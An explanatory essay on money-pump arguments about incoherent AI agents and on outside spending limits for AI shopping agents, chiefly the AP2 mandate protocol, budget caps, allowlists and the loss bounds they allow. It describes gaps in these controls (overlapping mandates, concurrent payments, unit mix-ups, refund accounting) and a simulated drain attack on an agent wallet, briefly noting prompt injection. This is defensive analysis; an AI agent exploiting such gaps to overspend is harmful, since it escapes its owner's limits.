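# Spending mandates, budget caps and approval rules as limits on what AI agents can lose

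## Money pumps, coherence and the case for outside spending limits

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. People now use such agents to shop, and the agent compares offers, picks one and pays with somebody else's money. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a paper on what such agents could do to markets, uses the term "proxy consumer" for this role. Nobody can specify a person's preferences perfectly, so what the agent buys may differ from what the person wants. Owners and payment companies therefore set limits that the agent cannot change, such as a monthly budget or a list of permitted sellers. From here on, "guardrail" means any limit that a person or other software enforces from outside the agent.

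These limits bear on an older argument from decision theory, the study of rational choice. Since the 1950s, philosophers and economists have discussed how agents with circular preferences can lose money through a series of trades, each of which they accept willingly. Some writers on AI predicted from this that such agents will not last, because somebody will correct them or replace them with consistent ones. That prediction may fail if spending limits stop the losses early enough.

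### A money pump with numbers

Suppose a shopping agent compares three pairs of headphones, A, B and C, on sound, battery life and comfort, and prefers whichever pair wins on at least two of the three. The headphones rank A, B, C on sound; B, C, A on battery life; and C, A, B on comfort. The agent then prefers A to B (better sound and comfort), B to C (better sound and battery life) and C to A (better battery life and comfort). Each preference is sensible on its own, but together they form a cycle, known as a preference cycle.

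The agent owns A, and a seller who stocks all three offers it a swap for $1 at a time.

| Swap | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $1 |
| 2 | C | B | $2 |
| 3 | B | A | $3 |

After three swaps the agent has the headphones it started with and $3 less. Its preferences have not changed, so the seller can begin again. An agent with $100 makes 33 rounds and one more swap, and ends with C and no money. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each accepted by the agent, that leaves it with what it had at the start and less money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces the name to 1965 and the first example to a 1955 work by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited Norman Dalkey. In his retelling, a dean takes $20 three times from a new professor who cannot settle on one of three job contracts.

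An agent that looks ahead can avoid this version. It knows that once it holds B it will pay to get A back, so accepting B at the second offer would leave it with A and $3 less than it started with. It would rather keep C. So it makes the first swap and refuses the second, having paid $1 for something it prefers to A.

Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer protects the agent. The agent again holds A. The seller first offers to end the dealing and let the agent keep A for a small fee. If the agent declines, the seller will offer to swap A for B, and if it declines that too, for C. The agent reasons backward from the last offer, where it would swap A for C. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less the fee. The agent prefers A even after the fee, so it pays for headphones it could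 have kept for free by refusing every offer. Gustafsson extends the sequence until the agent pays over $1,000,000, provided its preferences stay cyclic when the same sum of money is added to every option.

### Coherence

Coherence means having preferences that fit the axioms of expected utility theory. In that theory an agent gives every possible outcome *o* a number *u(o)*, its utility, and ranks an uncertain option *X* by the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities:

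EU(*X*) = Σ *p*<sub>X</sub>(*o*) · *u*(*o*)

Four axioms guarantee that such numbers exist, at least for options with finitely many outcomes. Completeness requires that the agent either ranks one of any two options above the other or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same chance of some third thing never reverses their order. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no change in the odds could compensate for them. Gustafsson finds compelling money pumps against violations of the first three axioms, but only something close to a money pump against violations of continuity.

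A preference cycle is the most obvious failure of coherence, since no three numbers can each be larger than the next all the way round. Other failures are harder to see. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introduction for readers interested in AI, gives the example of Alice, a trader who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade, whatever she thinks an orange is worth. Her trades are a "dominated strategy", meaning that another available strategy does strictly better.

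Purchasing agents could plausibly make mistakes of this sort even when nobody is trying to exploit them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an assistant choosing from a gym's ordinary price list. It agrees to a membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. Its owner now pays $6 a week, $52 a year more than for the original membership, and cannot attend the classes.

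### From possible losses to pressure

An agent that could lose money in this way will not necessarily change, but Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave reasons to expect that an AI would. He argued that adversaries have a reason to look for irrational behaviour and profit from it, so other agents push an economic actor towards rationality, much as competing species do in evolution. He thought markets and evolution act only on weaknesses that others are currently exploiting, whereas an AI able to improve itself would also remove weaknesses that nobody had yet found, as long as the repair did not take too many resources.

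Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the mathematical premise of the usual argument, which it sets out in three steps: agents that do not maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies; sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies; therefore, sufficiently advanced agents will be coherent. Spending limits matter to the second step, which needs selection pressure, meaning some process that makes costly behaviour rarer over time. Grace names three ways this could happen: the agent reforms itself, the process that produces agents makes them more coherent, or coherent agents win in competition. For an agent that shops on somebody's behalf, it helps to divide these routes slightly differently.

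Lost wealth is the most direct channel. A trader who deals on its own account has less to trade with after every bad swap. According to the market selection hypothesis, wealth shifts in this way to traders with accurate beliefs until the others no longer matter. A shopping agent, however, spends its owner's money, and the owner tops it up, so a loss does not by itself reduce what the agent can spend next month.

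The pressure then has to come through people. An owner who notices the waste can switch to another product. A developer can retrain the model, and may have a stronger reason than any single customer, because copies of one model are likely to share its faults. A flaw that costs each user $2 a month is hardly worth a complaint, but across a million users it comes to $24 million a year. The only other possibility is that the agent corrects itself, which is what Omohundro mainly had in mind.

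AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a short account with Grace as its primary author, concludes that incoherent agents face real pressure to become coherent but will not necessarily do so. For an agent to change of its own accord, four conditions must roughly hold. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough realistic chance of loss to give the problem priority, be moved by the prospect of loss to become consistent, and be able to alter its own preferences. The third condition is less certain to hold than it sounds, because the agent liked every one of the trades that made up the loss. If any condition fails, the incentive remains but the agent need not change, and AI Impacts allows that the force may act, "for all we know, so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Human behavior is some evidence for the weak reading,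 since, as Grace points out, people go on choosing incoherently in the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which a common pattern of choice fits no utility function.

AI Impacts adds that similar conditions apply to an outsider with power over the agent, such as its maker. The argument is then less specific to incoherence, because an owner wants the agent to buy what the owner wants. In Grace's example, you refuse to pay $13 for a ball, but your agent buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. You have a reason to correct the agent even if its preferences are perfectly coherent. Owners may therefore remove preference cycles only as a by-product of removing bad purchases, and leave alone any cycle that costs them little.

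Money pumps are also harder to detect than the headphone example suggests. A traveller who flies to Paris and back ends up where they started with less money, but the airline has not pumped them. A list of payments would not distinguish this trip from a money pump. Grace replies that the difference is whether the agent's preferences actually conflict, and that a real conflict creates a reason for the agent to change, however its behaviour looks. That seems right about the agent's own incentives, but it is less help to an owner who can see only the bank statement.

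### Who would run the pump?

A more practical doubt is that the seller in the example has to know the agent's cycle, stock all three goods, and keep the customer while charging for every swap. Competition makes the last of these difficult, because another shop can offer the same swap for less. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a result of this kind for consumers with a wide range of non-standard preferences and arbitrary beliefs about their own future behaviour. In competitive equilibrium, no consumer takes part in a sequence of trades that strictly reduces what they own, although a monopolist could exploit the same consumers. Their model requires preferences that are separable over time, so it does not cover every agent one could build, but it does suggest that the dean with three contracts in his desk makes money because he has no competitors.

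If money pumps are rare in competitive markets, they put little pressure on agents to have coherent preferences, even without a spending limit, so a cap has less pressure to remove. But cyclic preferences can waste resources even when nobody exploits them. In Omohundro's example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy. And a seller who finds a cycle in one widely used model has found it in many customers at once, which could make the search worthwhile.

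### Four limits

The limits now placed on AI agents resemble those on office purchase cards. GSA SmartPay's *Card/Account Holders and Approving Officials Purchase Training* describes the US government's version. Each card has a single purchase limit and a monthly purchase limit, and the system automatically declines a transaction that exceeds either. The programme can also block types of merchant by their category code. Many agencies require cardholders to get management approval before each purchase.

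Suppose an employee's card allows $500 for one purchase and $2,000 in a month, works only at three named suppliers, and requires a manager's signature for anything over $200. The $500 is a per-transaction limit, which caps any single payment. The $2,000 is a budget cap, which limits total spending under one authorisation. The three suppliers form an allowlist, the list of sellers or other payees the holder may pay. (Blocking certain merchant types, as the government card does, is looser because it leaves all other merchants available.) The $200 is an approval threshold, above which a person must confirm the payment.

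Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls*, documentation for companies whose agents pay for online services in digital currency, describes all four and also makes the comparison with human procurement. The agent never holds the keys that authorise a payment. It asks Fireblocks to sign, and Fireblocks checks the request against rules the company has set. The agent's own code contains no spending limit, and the company's rules hold even if an intruder takes over the machine on which the agent runs. Fireblocks also advises customers to keep little money in the agent's account, because the agent can't spend more than the balance, whatever the other rules allow.

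The four limits guard against different kinds of loss. GSA SmartPay warns against "splitting", in which a cardholder who needs a hundred widgets asks the shop to ring them up as two sales so that each stays under the limit. The rule against splitting exists because a per-transaction limit alone doesn't cap the total. A money pump made of $1 swaps is already split into small transactions, so each swap would pass under the $500 limit and the $200 threshold, and only the budget cap would end it.

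### Would a capped loss still matter?

Together, these pieces suggest that guardrails could let incoherent agents remain in use indefinitely. Selection pressure against such agents comes from their losses. A guardrail sets a loss bound, the most that can be lost whatever the agent or its counterparties do. If the bound is low enough, owners won't bother to switch agents, developers won't bother to retrain them, and the agents will have no reason to reform. In AI Impacts' terms, the guardrail leaves the inconsistency in place but is meant to keep the chance of loss from being large enough to deserve priority.

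The proposal is somewhat plausible at first, but we cannot assume that limits only weaken the pressure. An owner who sees a declined payment or a request for approval also learns that something is wrong, and might make a correction that a slow, unlimited loss would not prompt. Whether the proposal succeeds depends on three questions that are easy to confuse.

Whether a spending limit bounds an agent's total loss depends on what the limit counts, over what period, and whether enforcement works when somebody tries to get round it. A cap of $50 that renews every month permits $600 a year, and a cap on one authorisation does not limit the total if the agent can obtain another.

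Gustafsson notes that the payment in a money pump need not be money. It can be anything that leaves the agent worse off in a way it cares about. Omohundro's driver, for example, loses time and energy, and a budget cap in dollars would not count the hours lost.

A bounded loss can still put an agent far behind its rivals if the loss compounds. Suppose two trading agents start with $1,000 each and earn the same returns, but one also loses 1% of its wealth every month to bad swaps. Although each monthly loss is small and strictly limited, after five years that agent has about 55% of what its rival has. A shopping agent that wastes $10 of a fresh $1,000 allowance each month doesn't fall behind in this way, because its losses don't reduce the next month's allowance. Its owner gets slightly less for the money, and whether the agent stays in use depends on whether the owner compares it with another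 product.

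## What payment protocols let a user limit

Fireblocks' rules protect an account that one company controls. A shopper's agent usually has to pay a shop it has never dealt with, through a wallet and a card network that did not receive the shopper's instructions. The shop, wallet and network each need a way to learn what the agent may spend. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose and announced it in September 2025; version 0.2 followed in April 2026. AP2 centers on the spending mandate, a statement digitally signed by the user that sets out what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. The signature lets a shop or wallet confirm that the user approved the text and that nobody has altered it since.

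The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker. It also describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, as infeasible to prevent. AP2 therefore has other parties check each purchase against the mandate, rather than relying on the agent to behave well. According to the documentation, these checks ensure that "worst-case financial and logical impacts are strictly bounded" even when an agent chooses badly. This claim can be true only if the user has signed suitable limits and somebody enforces each of them.

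### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles. The shopping agent finds products, fills the cart and makes the purchase. The merchant sells the goods and is responsible for the price. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, manages the user's payment methods and releases them for purchases the user has authorised. The merchant payment processor handles the payment for the merchant. The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and approves a mandate, such as a page in a banking app.

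Only the trusted surface has to be free of language models. A merchant, processor or credential provider may use one to communicate, but it must check mandates in deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input. An agent therefore can't get around a wallet's limit through persuasion, provided the wallet follows the specification.

One company may take on several or all of the five roles. If the firm that supplies the shopping agent also ran the trusted surface and the credential provider, the user would depend largely on that firm's software to restrain its own agent. The limits would still be outside the language model, but fewer independent companies would check them.

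Each purchase needs two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the means of payment, and goes to the credential provider, the processor and, where there is one, the card network. The split is partly for privacy, since the wallet provider doesn't need to see the shopping list and the merchant doesn't need to know the budget. It also divides enforcement, with the merchant checking what the agent buys and the payment companies checking what it pays.

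Both mandates have an open and a closed form. A closed mandate authorises one finished cart at one price. An open mandate, which the user signs before any cart exists, lists constraints that a later purchase must meet.

If the user is present at checkout, they see the final cart and sign the closed mandates themselves. If they will be absent, they sign open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own digital key. The open mandate names that key, so a thief who copies the mandate but not the key can't spend with it. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. Money pumps are mainly a problem when the user is absent, because a user who signs every cart has a fair chance of noticing that the agent keeps swapping one pair of headphones for another.

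### The constraints

Version 0.2 defines ten constraints. These seven do most to limit what an agent buys and spends:

| Constraint | What the user sets | When a purchase passes |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | A maximum, a currency and optionally a minimum | The payment lies within the range and uses that currency |
| Budget | A maximum total and a currency | This payment plus all earlier ones under the mandate comes to no more than the maximum |
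| Recurrence | How often the agent may reuse the mandate, from daily to annually or on demand, and optionally how many times | Enough time has passed since the last use, and the number of uses is within the maximum |
| Allowed payees | The businesses that may receive the money | The payee is on the list |
| Allowed merchants | The shops where the agent may check out | The merchant is on the list |
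| Line items | Acceptable products and a quantity for each entry | The cart supplies every entry in full and contains nothing else |
| Execution date | An earliest date, a latest date or both | The payment date falls inside the window |

The amount range is a per-transaction limit, the budget is a budget cap, and the lists of payees and merchants are allowlists. Of the other three constraints, one restricts the agent to certain means of payment, one restricts it to certain companies that initiate payments for users, and one ties a Payment Mandate to its Checkout Mandate.

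The budget rule is a sum. If the user allows a total of *B* and the agent has already made payments *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>n</sub> under the mandate, a new payment *a* passes when

*a* + Σ *a*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *B*

Each payment that goes through is added to the total spent. With a budget of $1,000 and $640 already spent, a payment of $360 passes and one of $361 fails. The budget constraint has no renewal date, so a user who wants to allow $300 of groceries a month has to combine it with another constraint, such as execution dates. They could sign one mandate with a $300 budget and execution dates in December, and another for January.

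Line items take more work to check, because a product may satisfy more than one entry on the user's list. Suppose the first entry allows a red or blue pair of shoes, the second allows only a red pair, and the agent's cart contains one pair of each color. A program that assigns the red pair to the first entry cannot match the blue pair to the second, so it wrongly refuses the cart.

AP2 suggests treating the check of the cart against the user's list as a maximum-flow problem, a standard calculation of how much can pass through a network of pipes. One set of pipes represents the entries on the list, each as wide as the quantity required, and another represents the products in the cart. A pipe joins an entry to a product wherever the user would accept that product for that entry. The cart passes if the maximum flow equals both the total quantity the user asked for and the total quantity in the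 cart, so the merchant catches both missing and extra goods.

AP2's constraints describe which purchases a user would accept, but don't control how the agent chooses among them. For example, a user who would be happy with any of three pairs of headphones, A, B and C, could list all three with a quantity of one. The merchant would then accept a cart with any single pair and refuse a cart with two. The merchant would not check why the agent chose that pair or whether another shop sells it for less.

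Some ordinary requests are hard to express as AP2 constraints. In one AP2 example, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. An amount range can express the price limit, but version 0.2 has no constraint for "close to the main stage", and the nearest substitute is a list of particular products. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet a request may ask the user to come back and confirm. Companies may define their own constraints, but a verifier must treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as failed, which blocks the purchase.

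AP2 has no approval-threshold constraint, but the upper limit of the amount range can serve much the same purpose, because the agent needs the user's direct signature for anything above it. Merchants and credential providers can also send a purchase back to the user when they can't confirm that it meets the constraints, and a bank can challenge a payment as it would any other card transaction.

### One purchase from mandate to receipt

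AP2's documentation includes sample data for buying a pair of gold limited-edition sneakers in women's size 9. The shopping agent drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate allows one pair of these shoes from one shop, Demo Merchant. The Payment Mandate allows a payment of between $0 and $200, only to the same shop. The trusted surface shows the user both drafts and confirms the user's identity, for example by fingerprint. Once the user has approved, the company that provides the agent signs both mandates with its own key, and the user no longer needs to be present. AP2 accepts this in place of a signature with the user's key, as long as the agent can't use the company's key by itself. Both mandates expire after an hour, and the Payment Mandate contains a cryptographic hash of the Checkout Mandate that links the two.

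The agent puts the shoes in a cart, and the merchant returns a signed checkout for $199. The agent selects the open mandates that apply and writes a closed version of each. Both closed mandates contain a fingerprint of the merchant's checkout, so neither will work for a different cart. In the sample, the agent signs the closed Payment Mandate 13 seconds after the company signed the open one, and signs the closed Checkout Mandate 6 seconds after that.

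The credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates. It checks the signatures, confirms that $199 is within the range and that Demo Merchant is on the list of payees, and issues a payment token that replaces the card number and works only for this purchase. The agent passes the token to the merchant with the Checkout Mandates. The merchant compares these mandates with the current cart, checks the product and its own name against the user's constraints, and starts the payment. The merchant's processor then verifies the Payment Mandates again.

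Two receipts complete the purchase. The processor signs a payment receipt, which goes to the agent, the credential provider and the network. The merchant signs an order receipt, which goes to the agent. Together with the mandates, the receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute about what the user authorised. The specification leaves the procedure for resolving disputes to others.

### Requirements on verifiers and duties of the agent

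Several parties have to refuse a purchase that breaks the rules. The merchant must evaluate every constraint in the Checkout Mandate, and the credential provider and the network must do the same for the Payment Mandate. The processor must confirm that the payment token belongs to this checkout. All these checks run in deterministic code, so an agent can't skip them by misreading its instructions.

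Other rules bind only the agent. It chooses which open mandate to use, stores the receipts and, after a successful purchase, reduces what remains of the mandate. The most important of these rules is meant to prevent double spending. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another mandate until it has received a receipt rejecting the previous one. Suppose a user's open mandates allow a single purchase of up to $200 at either of two shops, and the agent signs a $199 cart at both shops at once. Both carts pass the amount test, because the test covers only one payment at a time. The credential provider, the network and the processor may reject overlapping mandates but are not required to. For a one-off purchase, the $200 limit therefore caps the total only if the agent's side follows the rule or one of these companies chooses to enforce it.

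This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the agent may be an attacker. The documentation offers a remedy, which is to keep the agent's signing key away from the language model. The model would ask a separate, deterministic program for a signature, and the program would check the mandate before signing. AP2 also requires that the model be unable to tamper with the receipts. A developer who builds the agent this way makes the duty an effective safeguard. But the documentation presents the separate program as one possible implementation, and a shop has no obvious way to tell whether a developer chose it.

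The rule is also too strict as written. An agent that has to wait for a rejection could never use a mandate again after a successful purchase, yet the recurrence constraint exists to allow exactly that. Developers presumably read the rule as applying only while a purchase is pending. (Attackers' attempts to get past these rules are a matter for the security tests.)

### Who keeps the running total

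A verifier can check an amount range using only the mandate and the current payment, but to check a budget it also needs to know about every earlier payment. AP2 states that somebody must track the total and add each approved amount to it, but does not specify who. The credential provider is the natural candidate because it sees every Payment Mandate it honours, but this works only if there is a single provider. AP2's example of allowed payment methods includes a card and an account on UPI, India's instant-payment system. If a different company manages each, neither will see the whole total unless they share records.

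PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* illustrates the difficulty with the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The first purchase costs $70, and the next two also fit within the limit. A fourth could exceed it even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong, and someone who saw only that purchase could not tell.

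EMVCo, the technical body that maintains the common specifications for payment cards, released a draft framework for agents' card payments on 1 September, open for comment until the end of that month (EMVCo, 2026). The draft proposes Intent Services, a shared layer that payment companies would use to register a consumer's instructions, look them up later and keep them current. Cases that may need such a shared record include cumulative budgets and recurring purchases, according to EMVCo. It intends the layer to complement signed mandates, which prove what the user authorised at the start but can't by themselves show how much of that authority is left. Finovate's *EMVCo Releases Framework for Card-Based Agentic Payments* reports that EMVCo is also exploring ways to identify agents and mark their transactions.

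### Other designs

AP2 spreads enforcement across several companies, while Fireblocks' spending controls and the US government's purchase card, both described earlier, each have one gatekeeper that handles every payment.

| | AP2 | Fireblocks' agent controls | US government purchase card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative cap | Budget over the life of one mandate | Budget cap, plus the balance in the agent's account | Monthly limit |
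| Per-payment cap | Amount range | Per-transaction limit | Single purchase limit |
| Payees | Lists of payees and merchants | Allowlist | Blocks on types of merchant |
| Human approval | The user signs each cart, or signs limits in advance | Approval above a threshold | Many agencies require a manager's approval before purchase |
| Who enforces | Credential provider, network, merchant and processor | Fireblocks, before it signs a payment | The card system, which declines the transaction |

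Fireblocks, the card system and AP2 offer similar limits, but they differ mainly in who can add up the payments. Fireblocks and the card system can each keep a running total without relying on anyone else, but each covers only its own account. An employee with two cards therefore has two monthly limits, and Fireblocks' rules do not cover money that a company has placed elsewhere. AP2 lets a user state limits that shops and wallets everywhere could read, so it needs an agreement about who keeps the total.

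Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to provide proof of the limits a user sets on an agent. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, describes it as the evidence layer alongside AP2's policy and coordination layer, though it doesn't depend on AP2. Verifiable Intent links the user to a cryptographic key, records the constraints on the agent in a signed statement, and shows each company only the part it needs. A card issuer can therefore check what the user approved without relying on the agent company's logs. This makes a limit easier to enforce on a single payment but doesn't solve the problem of the running total.

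Merchants will probably have to deal with several such schemes at once. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns them against waiting for a single winning protocol, because there probably won't be one. A user whose agent pays through two schemes could have a separate cap under each, and would have to add the caps to know the most the agent can spend.

### AP2 at the FIDO Alliance

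AP2 is not yet an industry standard. The FIDO Alliance (2026), best known for passkeys, announced on 28 April that Google had contributed AP2, and Mastercard Verifiable Intent, to its Payments Technical Working Group. That group, whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa, will review and develop both further, so the eventual rules may differ from version 0.2. A second working group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is studying how users can delegate actions to agents securely.

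The FIDO Alliance's status page, *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, describes the payment specifications as in development and the two contributions as a foundation that the group will evaluate. EMVCo's draft is a parallel effort, although Digital Transactions (2026) reports that EMVCo is working closely with the FIDO Alliance and the OpenID Foundation, another standards body. Several of the companies that would have to enforce AP2's limits are therefore helping to write the next version. That may make adoption more likely. It also gives them a say in whether an optional check, such as rejecting overlapping mandates, becomes compulsory.

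### What users sign and what companies build

A specification doesn't show what limits people choose. In AP2, the shopping agent drafts the mandate, including the limits, and the user approves the draft on the trusted surface. The user can read it carefully and insist on a lower cap, or just tap "accept" and adopt whatever cap the agent proposed, and the signature looks the same either way. The general format for mandates also makes constraints optional, so a valid signature doesn't guarantee a meaningful limit.

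Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, reports Meta's statement that purchases through its Muse agent averaged over $200. A $200 maximum like the sneaker mandate's would have stopped at least some of those purchases, and users who dislike interruptions might well set a higher one. The average is little evidence of what caps, if any, these shoppers had in place.

The text also does not establish that companies follow it. AP2's sample programs use mock payment providers so that developers can try the protocol without moving money. These programs can show that the messages work together, but not that a real wallet keeps an accurate total or refuses a payment that would exceed the limit. The FIDO Alliance certifies products for its existing standards and could eventually do the same for AP2.

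Even careful developers could interpret the current documentation differently. The recurrence rule permits a use as long as "the current occurrences" do not exceed the maximum. If a wallet leaves the pending payment out of that count, a mandate for 12 payments allows 13. The units of money are even less clear. The definition of the amount range calls for whole cents, and the sneaker mandate gives its $200 maximum as 20000, but the short example beside the definition uses 100.50. The budget rule does not specify a unit, and its example is 1000.00. If an agent's developer writes a $1,000 budget in cents, as 100000, and the wallet's developer expects dollars, the wallet will let the agent spend $100,000.

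## How much each kind of limit lets a money pump take

Suppose that every wallet keeps an accurate total, everyone agrees on the units and no payment bypasses the checks. The amount a money pump can take then depends on which limits the user chose and how the wallet treats money that comes back. The bounds here also assume that the agent can lose only the money it spends, so it can't run up debts or give away data, and nothing it buys is worth less than zero.

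### One mandate

Let *B* be the budget cap, *p* the per-transaction limit and *n* the largest number of payments the mandate allows. No payment exceeds *p*, so *n* payments come to at most *np*. The budget rule separately stops the total at *B*. Therefore

total paid ≤ min(*B*, *np*)

With a budget of $1,000, a limit of $100 per payment and at most 12 payments, *np* is $1,200, so the bound is the $1,000 budget. The agent reaches it after ten payments of $100. If the user allowed only eight payments, the bound would be $800 and the agent could not spend the full budget.

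The formula limits what the agent pays, which is usually more than what it loses. An agent that pays $80 for headphones worth $80 loses nothing. Ordinary purchases also use up the budget, so if the agent has already bought $700 of groceries at a fair price, a pump can take at most the remaining $300.

The agent's own preferences also limit the loss, because it will pay no more for a swap than the swap is worth to it. According to Gustafsson, a rational agent that strictly prefers one thing to another would give up something, perhaps very little, to get it. If an agent will pay at most *d* per swap, it loses at most *nd* over *n* swaps. An agent that would pay up to $5 a swap loses at most $60 in 12 payments, far less than the $1,000 the mandate permits. However, *d* may differ for another agent, and it isn't a guaranteed limit even for this one, because prompt injection might get the agent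 to pay for something it doesn't prefer at all.

### Limits that leave the total open

A per-transaction limit or an approval threshold does not by itself limit the total loss, because the total can be split into *k* small payments of *p*, which add up to *kp*, and *k* has no limit. A limit on the number of payments doesn't limit the total either, because each payment can be any size. An allowlist restricts who receives the money but not how much they receive.

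| Limits in force | Example | Most the agent can pay without asking anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Per-transaction limit | $100 | No bound |
| Number of payments | 12 | No bound |
| Allowlist | 3 shops | No bound |
| Approval threshold | $200 | No bound |
| Per-transaction limit and number of payments | $100 and 12 | $1,200 |
| Approval threshold and number of payments | $200 and 12 | $2,400 |
| Budget cap | $1,000 | $1,000 |

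An approval threshold would limit losses more if it applied to the running total. If a wallet required confirmation after every $200 of spending, however the agent divided it up, the agent could spend at most $200 between approvals.

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) tested this kind of slow loss on a simulated digital-currency wallet controlled by an agent. A per-transaction rule let each swap lose up to 3% of the amount sent, plus $25. The attacker ran an exchange that kept about 1.8% of every swap, and the agent made 20 to 30 swaps there. In nine of the ten versions of the attack, no swap broke the rule, so only a separate $5,000 budget per session stopped the drain, after losses of $4,530 to $4,760. Without any guard, the attacker took $5,700 to $10,800. A simple allowlist also stopped the attack, but only because the dishonest exchange was not on it.

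The single-transaction rule's $25 allowance can let small payments through despite the proportional limit. Under that rule alone, a $25 trade could return nothing and still pass.

### Renewals, replacements and simultaneous payments

A budget cap limits the spending under one authorisation during one period. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) states that, in a research system where agents pay for access to online services, the total payments accepted in one budget window can't exceed the budget. The system allows $10 per request and $100 per day, so an agent can make ten payments of the maximum size before it has to wait until midnight. Over 30 days it can spend up to $3,000.

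A cap of *B* per period allows losses of up to *mB* over *m* periods. A monthly cap therefore limits how fast the agent can lose money, but the possible total keeps growing for as long as the cap renews. Calendar periods also allow short bursts of spending. If a $300 cap resets on the first of the month, an agent can spend $300 on 31 January and another $300 the next day.

The limits of mandates that run at the same time also add up, like the limits on an employee's two cards, so the bound on the total loss is the sum of min(*B*, *np*) over all the mandates.

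Replacing a mandate can have the same effect by accident. *Amend a mandate*, documentation from the agent payments company Dakota, describes this problem in the company's earlier design. Users could not edit a signed mandate, so they raised a limit by cancelling the mandate and creating a new one, which started with nothing spent. If an agent had used $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit when its owner replaced the mandate with one for $20,000, it could spend $29,000 in total that month. Dakota now lets the owner amend the mandate without resetting the amount spent, so the same agent could spend only $11,000 more, for a total of $20,000.

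The bound also assumes that the wallet finishes counting one payment before it checks the next. Suppose a task has used $900 of its $1,000 budget, and five copies of the agent ask at the same moment how much is left. Each learns that it may spend $100, and together they take the total to $1,400. If *m* payments are checked against the same old total, the bound rises to

*B* + (*m* − 1)*p*

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested software that limits what agents spend on language-model calls and found that sub-agents sharing a budget without coordination overspent in all 30 test runs. They overspent in none when the software used a properly locked counter, which only one sub-agent can read and update at a time. This fix is routine for a single wallet but harder for several companies that have to share one total.

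### Refunds

Some money pumps return most of what the agent pays in each round. Suppose a shop sells each pair of headphones for $101 and buys back the old pair for $100, so every swap costs the agent $1. The user has set a budget of $1,000 and no limit on the number of payments.

If refunds don't restore the budget, the agent can make nine swaps, which use up $909. A tenth would exceed the budget by taking the total to $1,010. The agent loses $9 over the nine swaps.

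If refunds do restore the budget, each swap uses up only $1 of it in the end. The agent still needs $101 available at the start of a swap, which it has until it has lost $900. It therefore makes 900 swaps and loses $900. For a swap that costs *c* and returns *r*, the two bounds are:

- refunds ignored: loss ≤ (*B*/*c*) × (*c* − *r*)
- refunds restored: loss ≤ *B* − *r*

The same budget therefore permits a loss 100 times larger under one accounting rule than under the other. The budget rule in AP2's *Payment Mandate* does not mention refunds, so on a literal reading they don't restore the budget and the agent loses $9. But a wallet developer would have good reason to add refunds back to the budget. A shopper whose agent buys a $400 coat, returns it and orders another size has spent $400, and would be annoyed to find only $200 left of a $1,000 budget.

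Whether the wallet restores refunds matters much less if the number of payments is also limited. With at most 12 payments, the agent loses $9 if the wallet ignores refunds and $12 if it restores them. Slow refunds also limit the loss. If each refund takes five days and the mandate lasts 30 days, the agent can make six batches of nine swaps, and loses $54. The short expiry dates that AP2 recommends would reduce the loss further.

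Ignoring refunds protects the user only from a shop that bills this way. A shop that accepts the old headphones in exchange and charges a $1 fee per swap can take the whole budget in 1,000 swaps under either rule.

Ghosh's session budget avoids the problem by counting losses instead of payments. The guard values everything that leaves and enters the wallet, and deducts only the shortfall. A swap of $101 for something worth $100 uses up $1 of the budget, whether the shop bills it as a purchase with a refund or as a fee. This requires reliable prices, which are easier to find for digital currencies than for used headphones. The ordinary cost of trading also uses up the budget. In one test, Ghosh ran 200 harmless transactions in five sessions, and the budget blocked nine.

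### Loss as a share of the stake

The refund example suggests comparing pumps by dividing the loss by the money the agent has to put up, which works for budgets of any size. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) does this for inconsistent betting. It starts from a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent considers fair one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. A Dutch book exploits inconsistent probabilities much as a money pump exploits cyclic preferences.

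Suppose one ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and another pays $1 if it doesn't. An agent that buys both for $0.60 each has paid $1.20 and will receive exactly $1. It loses $0.20 for certain. The $1.20 is its escrow, the money it must set aside to cover the bets, so its rate of loss is

sure loss ÷ escrow = $0.20 ÷ $1.20 = 1/6

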